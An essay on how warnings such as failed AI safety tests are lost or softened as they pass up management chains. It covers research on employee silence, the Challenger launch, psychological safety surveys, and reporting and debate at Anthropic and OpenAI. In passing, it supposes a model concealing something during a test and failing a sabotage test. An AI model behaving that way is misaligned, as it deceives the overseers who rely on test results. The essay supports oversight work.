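Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani (1986) distinguished four ways people distort news as they report it upward: withholding it, passing on only part of what they received, summarizing it with a slant, and changing its content. A slanted summary is probably the hardest to catch in a lab. A manager can accurately write that a model passed 39 of 40 tests and still leave out the most important result, which is that the failed test was for sabotage.

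Hubbell (2000), in *Why Do Subordinates Lie to Their Superiors?*, describes Fulk and Mani's survey of more than 300 staff across eight ranks of a public utility. Subordinates communicated more when their superiors did, and distorted and withheld more information when their superiors withheld it from them. People who were unsure what their job required also distorted more. A lab can reduce that uncertainty by naming the person who must report a failed test.

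Herbert Simon noted an exception to this in the 1950s. Subordinates will usually pass on bad news that the boss would learn anyway, because they would rather the boss heard it from them. If executives can open the test log themselves, the tester gains little by waiting to report a bad result.

### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003) to find out why staff withhold concerns. According to the website Psych Safety, the interviewees were part-time MBA students with full-time jobs in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. All but six could recall an important concern they had not felt able to raise with their superiors, and roughly half were uncomfortable speaking up in general. They most often withheld doubts about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5%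 of them mentioned. Staff who think a research project is failing are in much the same position, since it is hard to say so without seeming to criticize whoever runs it.

In interviews with 40 business students, the most common reason for silence was fear of being seen negatively and so damaging relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would change nothing came third, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. The two reasons call for different remedies, because a promise not to punish anyone may reassure a frightened employee but won't persuade someone whose last three reports got no reply. The interviews show what kinds of reasons people have, but a sample this small and narrow can't establish how common each is elsewhere.

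A larger survey supports this finding. James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees, and 42% admitted withholding information, according to notes on their article *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence* on the blog someselectedstories. Gender, education and income made no statistical difference. Some of those who held back also spoke openly to their bosses about other things, so a manager whose team speaks openly may still not have heard everything.

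In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), Detert and Amy Edmondson described beliefs that keep people quiet even under a boss who has never punished anyone. The two began with interviews in a large corporation and then measured the beliefs by survey. They identified five:

- The boss helped create the present way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- One should not speak up without solid data or a solution.
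- One should not go over the boss's head.
- One should not raise a problem in front of others if it could embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up will damage one's career.

People bring these beliefs from their families and earlier jobs, and seldom check whether they hold under the current boss. A manager who has done nothing wrong can therefore have a team that stays silent. The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up is especially harmful in AI safety, because a researcher who waits for proof that a model concealed something during a test may get it only after the lab has released the model.

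Leaders also tend not to notice what they aren't being told. Tourish's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* describes a survey of 146 staff in a health care organization, backed by interviews and focus groups. Informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent, and the little they received made things look better than they were. The managers believed they received much more feedback than they did and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted. The study covers only one organization, but it is a good reason not to rely on executives' answers alone when looking for where bad news is lost.

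### Losses across layers

In the 1960s three economists explained why such losses matter more in large organizations. Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy*, and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy*, described how officials at each level of a hierarchy alter what passes through their hands. Oliver Williamson used the idea to explain what limits the size of firms, though he was mainly concerned with instructions that lose force on their way down. In the simplest version, each manager passes on a fraction a of the message he receives. After L handoffs, the fraction that remains is

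a^L

The number of handoffs depends on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. With a span of seven, a chief executive and two levels below come to 1 + 7 + 49 = 57 people, so in an organization of 50, news takes two handoffs to get from bottom to top. Three levels below the chief executive make room for 400 people, four for 2,801 and five for 19,608.

| People | Handoffs | Left at a = 0.9 | Left at a = 0.7 |
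|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 300 | 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 940 | 4 | 66% | 24% |
| 3,500 | 5 | 59% | 17% |

The laboratory experiments suggest that 0.7 is a reasonable guess for the share of important information that survives each handoff. Boyles and Wicker measured 63% and 77%, which would leave 10% and 27% after five handoffs. But none of these experiments followed a message through more than one handoff, and their subjects were playing roles.

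As an organization grows, the number of management layers rises far more slowly than the number of pairs of colleagues who would have to know each other. Anthropic's growth from 940 people to 5,300 multiplied the pairs by about 32, but it would have added only one handoff in the chain of command if each manager had kept the same number of direct reports. The same company may therefore lose candor between colleagues long before it loses much more in the chain of command.

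A second route for warnings helps more if it is separate from the first. If each manager has a 70% chance of passing on a warning intact, the warning has a 17% chance of surviving five handoffs. With three independent routes of that length, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 42%. This falls to 35% if all three routes end with the same two managers. A single route with only two handoffs does better, at 49%, so the arithmetic favors direct channels from staff to leaders.

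Flattening the hierarchy also reduces the number of handoffs. If each manager has 15 subordinates, an organization of 3,500 needs three handoffs instead of five, and at a = 0.7 the share of bad news that reaches the top doubles to 34%. But each manager then has half as much time for each subordinate, and if that lowered a to 0.55, the gain would disappear.

The formula assumes that every manager loses the same fraction, that the losses are unrelated, and that nobody higher up can restore what someone lower down removed. Downs himself rejected the last assumption. He pointed out that superiors know their subordinates slant reports, having once done so themselves, so they discount what they hear and check it against other sources. They may give two departments overlapping duties, ask outsiders, or speak to someone several levels down.

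Discounting works best on numbers with a steady bias. If a project lead always promises results two months too early, her director can add two months. But the director can't adjust for a failed test that nobody mentioned. Discounting can also penalize honesty. If the lead gives an accurate date, her director will still add two months, and next time she may shorten her estimate to compensate. Cross-checking avoids this problem but takes more of the director's time.

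Staff sometimes create a second route by going over a manager's head. In Jeffrey Kassing's 2009 survey of about 150 employees, summarized by strategy+business, the most common reason was that the manager had ignored a complaint or had promised to act and then hadn't. An executive who receives such a complaint learns about both the original problem and the manager's failure to act on it.

### The Challenger launch

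On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop NASA from launching the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Their company built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which used rubber O-rings to seal their joints. The forecast was for freezing weather, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued by teleconference that cold O-rings might not seal the joints in time to hold back hot gas. Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight.

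Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who oversaw the boosters, objected strongly. Thiokol's executives asked for a break to confer off the line. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. The Marshall managers didn't tell the officials above them, who made the final decision, that engineers had objected to launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

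The engineers gave the warning in full to their vice president, who supported it at first. Thiokol's executives reversed it during the break, and Marshall's managers then kept the dispute from their superiors. The warning therefore did not fade a little at each handoff, as the formula a^L implies. More courage among the engineers would not have helped much, since they had already spoken up.

Better evidence might have changed the decision to launch Challenger. The engineers were used to having to prove that a launch was safe, but this time they had been asked to prove that it was unsafe. Discussion of the earlier flights centered on those with damaged O-rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four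 of the colder ones. The engineers had access to those records, but nobody had put them on one chart.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found a much wider gap between engineers and managers over the shuttle's general safety. In his appendix to the report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. He observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The Decision Lab puts the engineers' estimate at 1 in 200 to 1 in 300 and suggests that people at each rank made the estimate a little more favorable before passing it on.

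That explanation is possible but unproven. To get from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000 in five handoffs, each person would have to divide the risk by about 3.5. The managers may instead have never received the engineers' estimate and started from their own confidence in the shuttle. A leader can tell which happened by asking where a figure came from. If she traces it back and finds no test or calculation, there was no estimate for anyone to distort on its way up.

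In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the disaster happened mainly because engineers and managers had together come, over several years, to treat damaged O-rings as an acceptable risk. The usual account instead blames managers for suppressing dissent or knowingly gambling with lives. Vaughan found that each time a shuttle came back safely with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, found a reason why the seals would still hold, and recorded that judgment in formal reviews. She called this the normalization of deviance. When the engineers objected to the launch in January 1986, they were contradicting a position they had helped establish, and the Marshall managers, in her account, followed the rules on what they had to report.

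Vaughan's account explains better than the mum effect why experienced people agreed to fly with a known fault. The lost objection still mattered, since the officials at the top might have delayed the launch if they had heard it. But encouraging people to speak up isn't enough to stop an organization from gradually accepting more risk. Suppose a lab requires a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, accepts 98% for one release because nothing went wrong last time, and then 97% for the next. Everyone reports the results truthfully, yet the share of dangerous requests the model fails to refuse triples from 1% to 3%. Comparing each result with the original limit as well as the previous release would expose the drift. A lab can also require managers to report a serious objection even when they believe they have resolved it. On Vaughan's reading, NASA's rules did not require this.

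### Reporting lines at Anthropic and OpenAI

Little is public about how many managers stand between a safety researcher and the head of a frontier lab. The most detailed account, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV Profit before Anthropic went public, covers only the top of the company. According to the article, Dario Amodei had one direct report, his chief of staff, Avital Balwit. The other executives reported to his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, who reported to the board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had about half a dozen direct reports, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had 60.

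Bad news that follows Anthropic's line of management therefore reaches Daniela Amodei and then the board, without having to pass through Dario Amodei, the chief executive. He depends on his sister, his chief of staff or his own conversations to hear it. If he hears it mainly from his sister and his chief of staff, each of them greatly influences what he knows.

The arrangement does not show that he hears less than other chief executives, because he can also talk to people he doesn't manage. He said that not managing executives was "incredibly freeing" and that he spent probably half his time talking to staff about the company's culture. Meeting each of 60 direct reports for half an hour a week would take 30 hours, leaving little time for anyone further down. Raffaella Sadun, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Bloomberg that having few direct reports can suit a chief executive whose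 company faces a stream of new, high-stakes problems that need judgment from the top.

A leader can also spend a lot of time talking to staff without hearing bad news from them. In Anthropic's companywide meetings, called "vision quests", Amodei reflects on a wide range of subjects. Fulk and Mani's results give some reason to think that when a leader is open with staff, they are more open in return, but their study looked at people and their immediate supervisors, who know each other far better than a chief executive knows most of 5,300 employees.

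The number of direct reports is even less informative for OpenAI. Six executives could each be two or five handoffs away from the people who run safety tests. An outsider would learn more from knowing who receives a failed test result first, whether that person is also responsible for the release date, and who else gets the result at the same time. Neither company's list of direct reports includes this information.

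### Tracing old failures

An organization can find where bad news is lost by tracing past failures up the chain of command. Someone outside that chain picks, say, 20 failed tests from the past year's logs. People who know the subject but not the outcome confirm that each was important, as the judges did in O'Reilly and Roberts's experiment. The investigator then asks every manager along the route what they knew and when, and checks the answers against emails and meeting notes, since people tend to remember having been told.

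Suppose the team leads had heard of 19 of the 20 failures, the department heads of 16 and the executives of 6, all before the release decision. The first handoff kept 95%, the second 84% and the third 38%. Overall, 30% got through, the same total as if each handoff had kept about 67%. A director who knew only the total might send every manager on a communication course, even though most of the loss occurred between the department heads and the executives.

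Twenty cases are too few to judge an individual manager, and the department heads may have had a good reason. For example, an executive may have told them to bring only problems they had already solved. The exercise also misses failures that nobody recorded. To find some of those, the investigator can rerun a few tests that the model supposedly passed, or ask the people who ran them which results they doubted.

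## Measuring whether people feel safe to speak

Tracing old failures shows what managers did with bad news that somebody wrote down, but it reveals much less about concerns that nobody raised. To learn about those, an organization has to ask its staff. Most researchers use a short survey by Amy Edmondson, who later worked with James Detert on the beliefs that keep people quiet.

### Edmondson's seven items

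The survey comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999). Team members rate how accurately seven statements describe their team, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three describe an unsafe team, where members hold mistakes against each other, sometimes reject people for being different, and are hard to ask for help. The other four describe a safe team, where members can bring up problems and tough issues, can take a risk, don't undermine each other's efforts, and value and use each other's skills. The researcher reverses the answers to the three negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages all seven answers.

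A team's average score means little unless its members roughly agree. If half a team answers 7 and half answers 3, it has the same average as a team where everyone answers 5, but its members have no shared belief to measure. Edmondson therefore treated safety as a property of a team only when its members had similar perceptions of it. She also distinguished safety from closeness, because members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree.

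Edmondson studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safer speaking up did more of what she called learning behavior, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback, experimenting and talking about errors. Once she took safety into account, a team's confidence in its own abilities made no further difference to learning behavior. Safer teams also performed better, and the results were consistent with her prediction that this was because they learned more. But all the teams belonged to one company, and a team that is doing well may find it easier to be relaxed about mistakes. Edmondson also noted that learning takes time and could make a team less efficient at routine work that needs little improvement.

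Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) pooled 136 samples, with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups, in *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension*. Psychological safety was associated with better performance and more voluntary help for colleagues, even after they accounted for how engaged people were and how well they got on with their leaders. The link therefore holds beyond a single workplace. Because the meta-analysis relies on correlations, it can't establish whether safety or performance came first.

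### Why better wards reported more errors

Counts of reported problems can mislead badly, though managers often prefer them to asking people how they feel. Edmondson found this in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which used data on drug errors from eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff, and 159 of 289 replied.

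She expected well-led units to have fewer errors. Instead, units had more detected errors when staff rated their nurse manager's coaching higher (a correlation of 0.74) and when staff thought their unit performed better (0.76). In a talk to the Association of American Medical Colleges, she recalled thinking that "maybe better teams don't make more mistakes" but might just be more willing to talk about them.

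A second researcher's observations supported that reading. Without knowing the error rates or the survey results, the researcher observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In her later paper, Edmondson quoted a nurse who explained that mistakes with such toxic drugs were serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse on another team at the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

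Errors known only because someone volunteered them had a correlation of 0.79 with the manager's coaching, while for errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. We would expect this if good managers made people more willing to report errors without causing more of them. But with eight units, chance could produce a gap of that size. Even the main correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. Edmondson accepted that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

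Suppose one safety team makes 30 mistakes in a quarter and reports 20% of them, while another makes 20 and reports 80%. The first team reports 6 and the second 16, so a director who goes by the count will wrongly conclude that the first team made fewer mistakes. She can learn more by having someone from outside both teams check a sample of each team's logs, as the investigators checked the charts. If the checker finds ten mistakes in each sample, and one team had reported two of them and the other eight, the difference between the teams is in reporting. Counts of formal complaints can mislead in the same way.

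Edmondson told Harvard Magazine in *Secret Errors Kill* that these differences belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to the culture of a whole hospital. A lab with 200 such groups can't learn much about any of them from one company-wide score.

### How newcomers lose their confidence

*Paradise Lost (and Restored?)* (Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson, 2025) found, in a study of more than 10,000 healthcare workers, that people did not feel safer as they got to know their colleagues. According to CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, the workers were in the United States and the data ran from 2017 to 2021. *Why Neglecting New Hire Ideas Hurts Revenue* (2024) describes surveys every two years in which staff used a five-point scale to rate statements, such as that they could report patient safety mistakes without fear of punishment.

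Staff with less than a year in the job felt safer than longer-serving colleagues, but they quickly lost that feeling and took years to regain it. The pattern held across demographic groups, according to Roberto (2024), who quotes the researchers' article in the Harvard Business Review.

The researchers' explanation is that newcomers get a grace period, when colleagues see them as still learning and they risk little by asking a basic question or admitting a mistake. Later, everyone expects them to be competent. *Why Neglecting New Hire Ideas Hurts Revenue* offers another explanation, which is that new hires believe what an organization says about its openness until they see how their colleagues and superiors behave. A team could respond to the end of the grace period by having its senior members ask basic questions too, but if the second explanation is right, that would achieve little as long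 as managers kept punishing people who raised problems.

Newcomers lost less confidence if people in their department generally felt safe. The longer people stayed, the more their scores depended on their own dispositions and experiences and the less on the department. Bransby and colleagues therefore suggest that investing in psychological safety may benefit new employees most. If a researcher went quiet three years ago, a manager who wants to hear from her may have to find out what happened to her in particular.

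The study has some weaknesses. The surveys were two years apart, so nobody answered twice in their first year, and the estimate of how quickly safety fell early on relies partly on comparing different people. The later recovery may be partly an illusion if the people who felt least safe resigned and stopped filling in the survey. The period also includes the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Kerrissey, Edmondson and another colleague argued in 2024 that psychological safety is most likely to dwindle in a crisis. Someone who joined in 2019 and felt less safe in 2021 might therefore have felt less safe in any job.

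### Safety and accountability in New York schools

*When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known challenge to the idea that more psychological safety is always better. The study used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 New York City public schools over three years, about 100 per school each year. It also measured felt accountability, which is roughly how far teachers expected to have to answer for their results.

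Schools where teachers felt safer were, other things equal, less likely to meet their federal performance target, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to meet it. To the researchers' surprise, schools did best over time with relatively low safety and relatively high accountability. They suggested that without accountability to direct people's attention, a comfortable workplace can become a "complaining zone" where staff speak freely about things that don't improve the work.

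*When Is Psychological Safety Helpful in Organizations?* suggests that safety alone isn't enough. At a lab, for example, staff might talk frankly every week about a failed test without anyone having to fix the problem or explain why it remains. The study does not show that fear is good for performance. Even its "low" level of safety was 2.6 on a four-point scale, about the middle. Performance was judged pass or fail from test scores, a measure the researchers themselves called controversial. Teachers also work mostly alone in classrooms, so a colleague's silence about a mistake does less damage than it would on a hospital ward.

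### Rank, and how far the findings carry

Researchers have studied rank less than teams. Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units for a 2006 paper and found that physicians generally felt safer speaking up than nurses or respiratory therapists. The gap varied between units, partly with the leader's behavior. Rank and tenure are easy to confuse because people who stay tend to be promoted. If promotion makes people feel safer and time in the job makes them feel less safe, the two effects can cancel out in a chart that shows only rank or only tenure.

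A team that tests AI models resembles a hospital ward more than a school. Edmondson began her 1996 paper with a heart patient who was given lidocaine instead of heparin. At least six professionals had been responsible for his care before an evening nurse noticed the wrong bag. Safety tests also involve several people working in turn, and someone who sees an earlier person's mistake has to be willing to mention it.

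The nurse could check the bag against a prescription, but a researcher who gets a strange result often can't tell whether she has found a dangerous model or a bug in her own code. If she reports it, she risks looking foolish as well as disloyal. The grace period may therefore matter more in a lab, where even experienced people often have to admit that they don't know, though none of these studies tested that.

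Edmondson's scale also measures only some of the candor a lab needs. Its seven items cover mistakes, help, risk and problems inside a team. Someone who would admit to her teammates that she broke a test might still be afraid to tell the chief executive that the company should not release the model. A lab could therefore score well on every item and still hear little disagreement about strategy.

### How an average can rise while everyone's score falls

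The hospital findings create a problem for any growing organization that tracks its average score. Suppose that in year one, newcomers make up 20% of the staff and score 6.0 out of 7, while veterans score 5.0. After heavy hiring, newcomers make up 60% of the staff in year two and score 5.8, while veterans score 4.7. The average rises from 5.20 to 5.36 even though both groups' scores fell.

| | Newcomers | Veterans | Everyone |
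|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20% of staff, score 6.0 | 80% of staff, score 5.0 | 5.20 |
| Year two | 60% of staff, score 5.8 | 40% of staff, score 4.7 | 5.36 |
| Year two, with year-one shares | 20% of staff, score 5.8 | 80% of staff, score 4.7 | 4.92 |

The average rises from 5.20 to 5.36 even though both groups feel less safe than their counterparts did a year earlier. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the mix of staff had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by 0.28. Hiring so many confident newcomers added 0.44, which more than offset that drop.

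Scores fell more among people who were there in both years than the table suggests. If nobody left, the veterans of year two are the entire staff of year one, including that year's newcomers. Their average fell half a point, from 5.20 to 4.7.

The problem becomes visible only when hiring slows. Suppose that in year three newcomers are again 20% of the staff and both groups score the same as they did in year two. The average drops from 5.36 to 4.92. Leaders will look for a cause in year three, although the damage happened in year two.

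### Anthropic's nine months

If nobody has left, a company where 60% of staff are newcomers, as in this example, is two and a half times the size it was a year earlier. Anthropic grew slightly faster than that in the year to September 2026.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in a post of 19 November 2026 that median tenure at Anthropic was roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. He inferred this from the company's age and rapid hiring. Anthropic has not disclosed a figure.

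His estimate is plausible. If Observer's figure of about 2,300 people at the end of 2025 is right, at least 57% of Anthropic's staff on 30 September 2026 had joined in the previous nine months. But press figures for Anthropic have tended to be too low. If it already had more than 2,650 people at the end of 2025 and few have left, median tenure in September was above nine months.

Median tenure can be short because many employees are new, even if few people leave. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Those figures predate the 2026 hiring, but they suggest that the median is low because so many people have just arrived.

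If Anthropic's newcomers resemble the hospital workers, a company-wide survey taken now would give a flattering result. Staff who joined in the summer of 2026 would still be in their grace period, and the scores of those who joined in 2024 would hardly affect the average. But the comparison with hospital workers could fail because people who joined Anthropic at different times may have different amounts of money at stake. Kedrosky pointed out that early employees may hold stock while later ones got theirs at much higher prices. IBTimes UK reported an average exercise price of $2.89 for the company's outstanding options, and its shares went on sale at $83. If longer-serving staff said they felt less safe, the cause could be lost confidence or having more money to lose. A survey could help separate the two by asking people for the price range of their first grant.

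### Running the survey

An organization should break its results down by tenure, level and team. Useful tenure bands might be under six months, six to twelve months, one to two years, and longer. The analyst should also recalculate the average with the previous year's shares, as in the last row of the table. Following the same people from one survey to the next is even better. An outside firm can do this by giving each person a code and never showing the employer which code belongs to whom.

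Breaking survey results down more finely makes it easier to identify people. Suppose a report shows an average of 5.0 for a team of nine, and 5.3 for the eight members who have been there for over a year. The nine scores add up to 45 and the eight to 42.4, so the newcomer scored 2.6. Her manager can work this out even though the report doesn't show her score. A rule against reporting groups of fewer than, say, eight people would not have prevented this, because both groups were large enough. The rule also has to cover the people left over when one subtracts a group from another.

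Breaking survey results down by seniority is especially difficult in AI labs because they employ few junior researchers. At Anthropic, the share of junior employees in technical departments has fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, according to Financial Express. At 14%, a technical team of 14 has about two juniors. The analyst can combine juniors' answers from several teams, which protects their anonymity but hides which manager they are afraid of. That seems acceptable, since juniors who think their manager can identify them won't answer honestly anyway.

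Small groups also produce unstable scores. If a person's answer varies by about a point with mood and recent events, the average for eight people typically varies by a third of a point, and the average for 200 people by 0.07. A director who changes a team's rating from "good" to "bad" because its score fell from 5.4 to 5.1 is probably reacting to noise. Combining two or three surveys reduces this noise. An institute of 25 people may not be able to publish any breakdown safely, and could learn more from an outside interviewer who talks to everyone and reports only the themes that several people raised.

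The people who feel least safe may not answer the survey. Suppose 70% of the staff respond and average 5.6, while the other 30% would have averaged 4.0. The true average is about 5.1. Since nobody knows what the missing people would have said, the report should at least give the response rate for each group. A team whose rate falls from 90% to 50% deserves attention whatever its score.

Edmondson's items measure what people believe about their team, but people who believe they can speak up may still stay quiet. The survey should also ask about a particular event: "In the past three months, did you have a concern about a test result, a commitment, a project or our strategy? Did you raise the most recent one with someone who could act on it?" People who did not raise it can tick a reason, such as fear of the consequences, doubt that anything would change, or a lack of proof. The first question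 distinguishes people who withheld a concern from those who had none.

Suppose 50 people in each of two departments answer. In the first, 10 had a concern and 6 of them withheld it. In the second, 30 had a concern and 9 of them withheld it. More people withheld a concern in the second department, but they were only 30% of those who had one, compared with 60% in the first. The form should not ask for details of the concern, because in a small team the subject alone can reveal who filled it in.

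No frontier lab appears to publish results of this kind. Anthropic does publish research on its own staff, but its 2026 employment report, which drew on employment records, surveys and 17 interviews, was about hiring and AI use. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire released for a study of how engineers use its models, asks for each person's team, start date and number of direct reports, so the company already knows how to collect the categories a survey about speaking up would need. The questionnaire also starts by asking for the person's name, which does little harm when the subject is how often someone uses Claude but would make answers about fear unreliable.

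## Running open argument between staff and leaders

A director can learn from an anonymous survey that a third of her staff are holding something back, but not what it is. To find out, she needs people who will disagree with her under their own names, often in front of colleagues. In a team of fifteen, this can happen over lunch. At the large labs, much of it happens on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and in company-wide meetings.

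### Notebooks and all-staff talks at Anthropic

Every Anthropic employee has a "notebook", a personal Slack channel that colleagues can join and read. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, told Lenny's Newsletter in April 2026 that people use it like a private Twitter feed, posting what they are working on and what they think. An engineer can follow a researcher's thoughts without asking for a meeting. After one all-staff meeting, an employee objected in Dario Amodei's notebook to how he had put something, which set off a big debate. Avasare said leaders encourage staff to challenge them publicly like this.

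Amodei also speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he brings a three- or four-page document, talks through three or four topics, such as the company's models or geopolitics, and then answers questions. Between talks he writes on Slack, often about worries that staff have raised in internal surveys. He said this kind of direct contact is hard to achieve when messages pass down a chain "six levels deep". Speaking directly also prevents managers from softening his message. Of these channels, though, only the questions and the Slack exchanges let staff give him information.

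Both descriptions come from the company. Digital Today also covered the notebooks, but it was relaying a Business Insider report on Avasare's podcast appearance, so it is not a separate source. Independent reporting supports the claim that Amodei tells his staff a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence that they argue back. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that Amodei had discussed his thoughts openly on Slack since the company's early days. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic and described his memos and talks in similar terms, according to long extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

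### Debate at OpenAI

OpenAI has mostly described open argument as a norm. When it published its policy on raising concerns in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) called "rigorous debate about AI" essential to making the technology safe. On 9 October, while defending the dismissal of three safety researchers, its research leaders wrote that debates about safety and research happen there every day, "often spirited and highly critical", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported the researchers' warning of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. A company in such a dispute would probably describe its debates as lively whether or not they were, so the statement is weak evidence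 of how people argue there.

The public actions of named employees are better evidence. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X to the subpoenas the company had sent to some of its nonprofit critics. He wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career. OpenAI kept him, and in February 2026 made him chief futurist when it disbanded the team he had led. So a senior employee could criticize the company under his own name and stay, but he wasn't sure of that beforehand, and a junior researcher might reasonably be even less sure.

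Practice probably also differs between teams. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year the engineer Calvin French-Owen worked there. He wrote that communication and reporting structures break at that speed, and that "there's no single OpenAI experience", according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*. Edmondson found the same kind of variation within hospitals.

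### How leaders' conduct affects voice

James Detert and Ethan Burris's 2007 paper *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* compared two ways managers might encourage employees to speak up, using data from 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. One was transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision. The other was openness, which means subordinates believe the boss listens, considers their ideas fairly and at least sometimes acts on them. Openness was more consistently related to speaking up, even after accounting for employees' personality, job satisfaction and background. Psychological safety largely explained this link, and managers' behavior mattered most for the best performers.

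Amodei's talks are closer to the first kind of leadership, since he mainly explains what the company is for and where it is going. His replies to objections are closer to the second, openness. If the restaurant findings carry over, a chief executive would do more for candor by spending an extra hour answering questions than by giving a longer speech. But the data are correlational, and managers may become more open because their staff already bring them useful ideas.

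Nembhard and Edmondson also measured leaders' conduct in their survey of about 1,400 staff in neonatal intensive care units. They defined inclusive leaders as those who invited and appreciated other people's contributions, for example by asking nurses and respiratory therapists for their views. Physicians felt safer than these colleagues, but the gap was smaller in units with more inclusive leaders. Staff who felt safer also took a larger part in improving their unit's work. The same people rated both their leaders and their own sense of safety, so someone could have rated both highly just from being happy at work.

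In *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, Silvia Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe report a randomized trial in a global healthcare company with more than 1,000 teams. They encouraged a randomly chosen group of managers to hold frequent one-on-one meetings focused on each employee's needs. Psychological safety rose in those managers' teams compared with teams whose managers carried on as before. Because the selection was random, the difference can't be explained by better managers choosing to hold more meetings.

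None of the three studies counted the concerns that leaders heard, so a lab can't use them to estimate how many more failed tests would reach its executives. The studies do suggest that immediate managers matter a great deal. A chief executive can't regularly meet 5,300 people individually, but a manager with seven subordinates can give each of them half an hour in an afternoon.

### Fear and futility

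A simple calculation shows why fear of punishment and the belief that speaking is useless need different remedies. Suppose someone with a concern speaks up only when

pB − qC − t

is above zero. Here p is the chance that speaking changes the decision and B is how much she values the change. The chance of punishment is q, its cost to her is C, and t is the cost in time and effort. Let B be 10, C be 20 and t be 0.5. A frightened researcher thinks she has a 30% chance of changing the decision and a 20% chance of suffering for it. A discouraged colleague fears nothing but puts his chance of changing anything at 2%.

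| | As things stand | No risk of punishment | A 30% chance of changing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened researcher | −1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Discouraged researcher | −0.3 | −0.3 | 2.5 |

Some researchers stay silent because they fear punishment, and others because they doubt their objections will be taken seriously. Many have both reasons, and people don't weigh them precisely. But a leader who only protects people from punishment, or only takes objections seriously, should expect to hear from only some of those who were silent.

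Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of speaking up in vain. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, he said that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and slowing the release of new products. Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed. This is one side's account. If it is right, Altman had already listened and said he agreed, so a promise not to punish Kokotajlo would have made no difference. A refusal with reasons might have served Kokotajlo better, because he could have responded to them.

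Researchers disagree about whether fear or futility more often keeps people silent. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees cited fear more often, while respondents to the survey by Detert, Burris and Harrison cited futility more often. The mix probably varies between workplaces. A lab can learn its own mix from the survey question that asks people why they withheld their most recent concern.

### Debate without decisions

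The employee who objected in Amodei's notebook complained about how he had said something. Avasare offered the episode as proof of openness. It suggests that someone felt safe enough to criticize the chief executive in writing, but it doesn't show that such criticism changes what the company does. OpenAI's statement about daily debate has the same limitation, since it describes how often people argue and in what tone. Digital Today relayed the view that how a company reviews objections matters more than openness itself.

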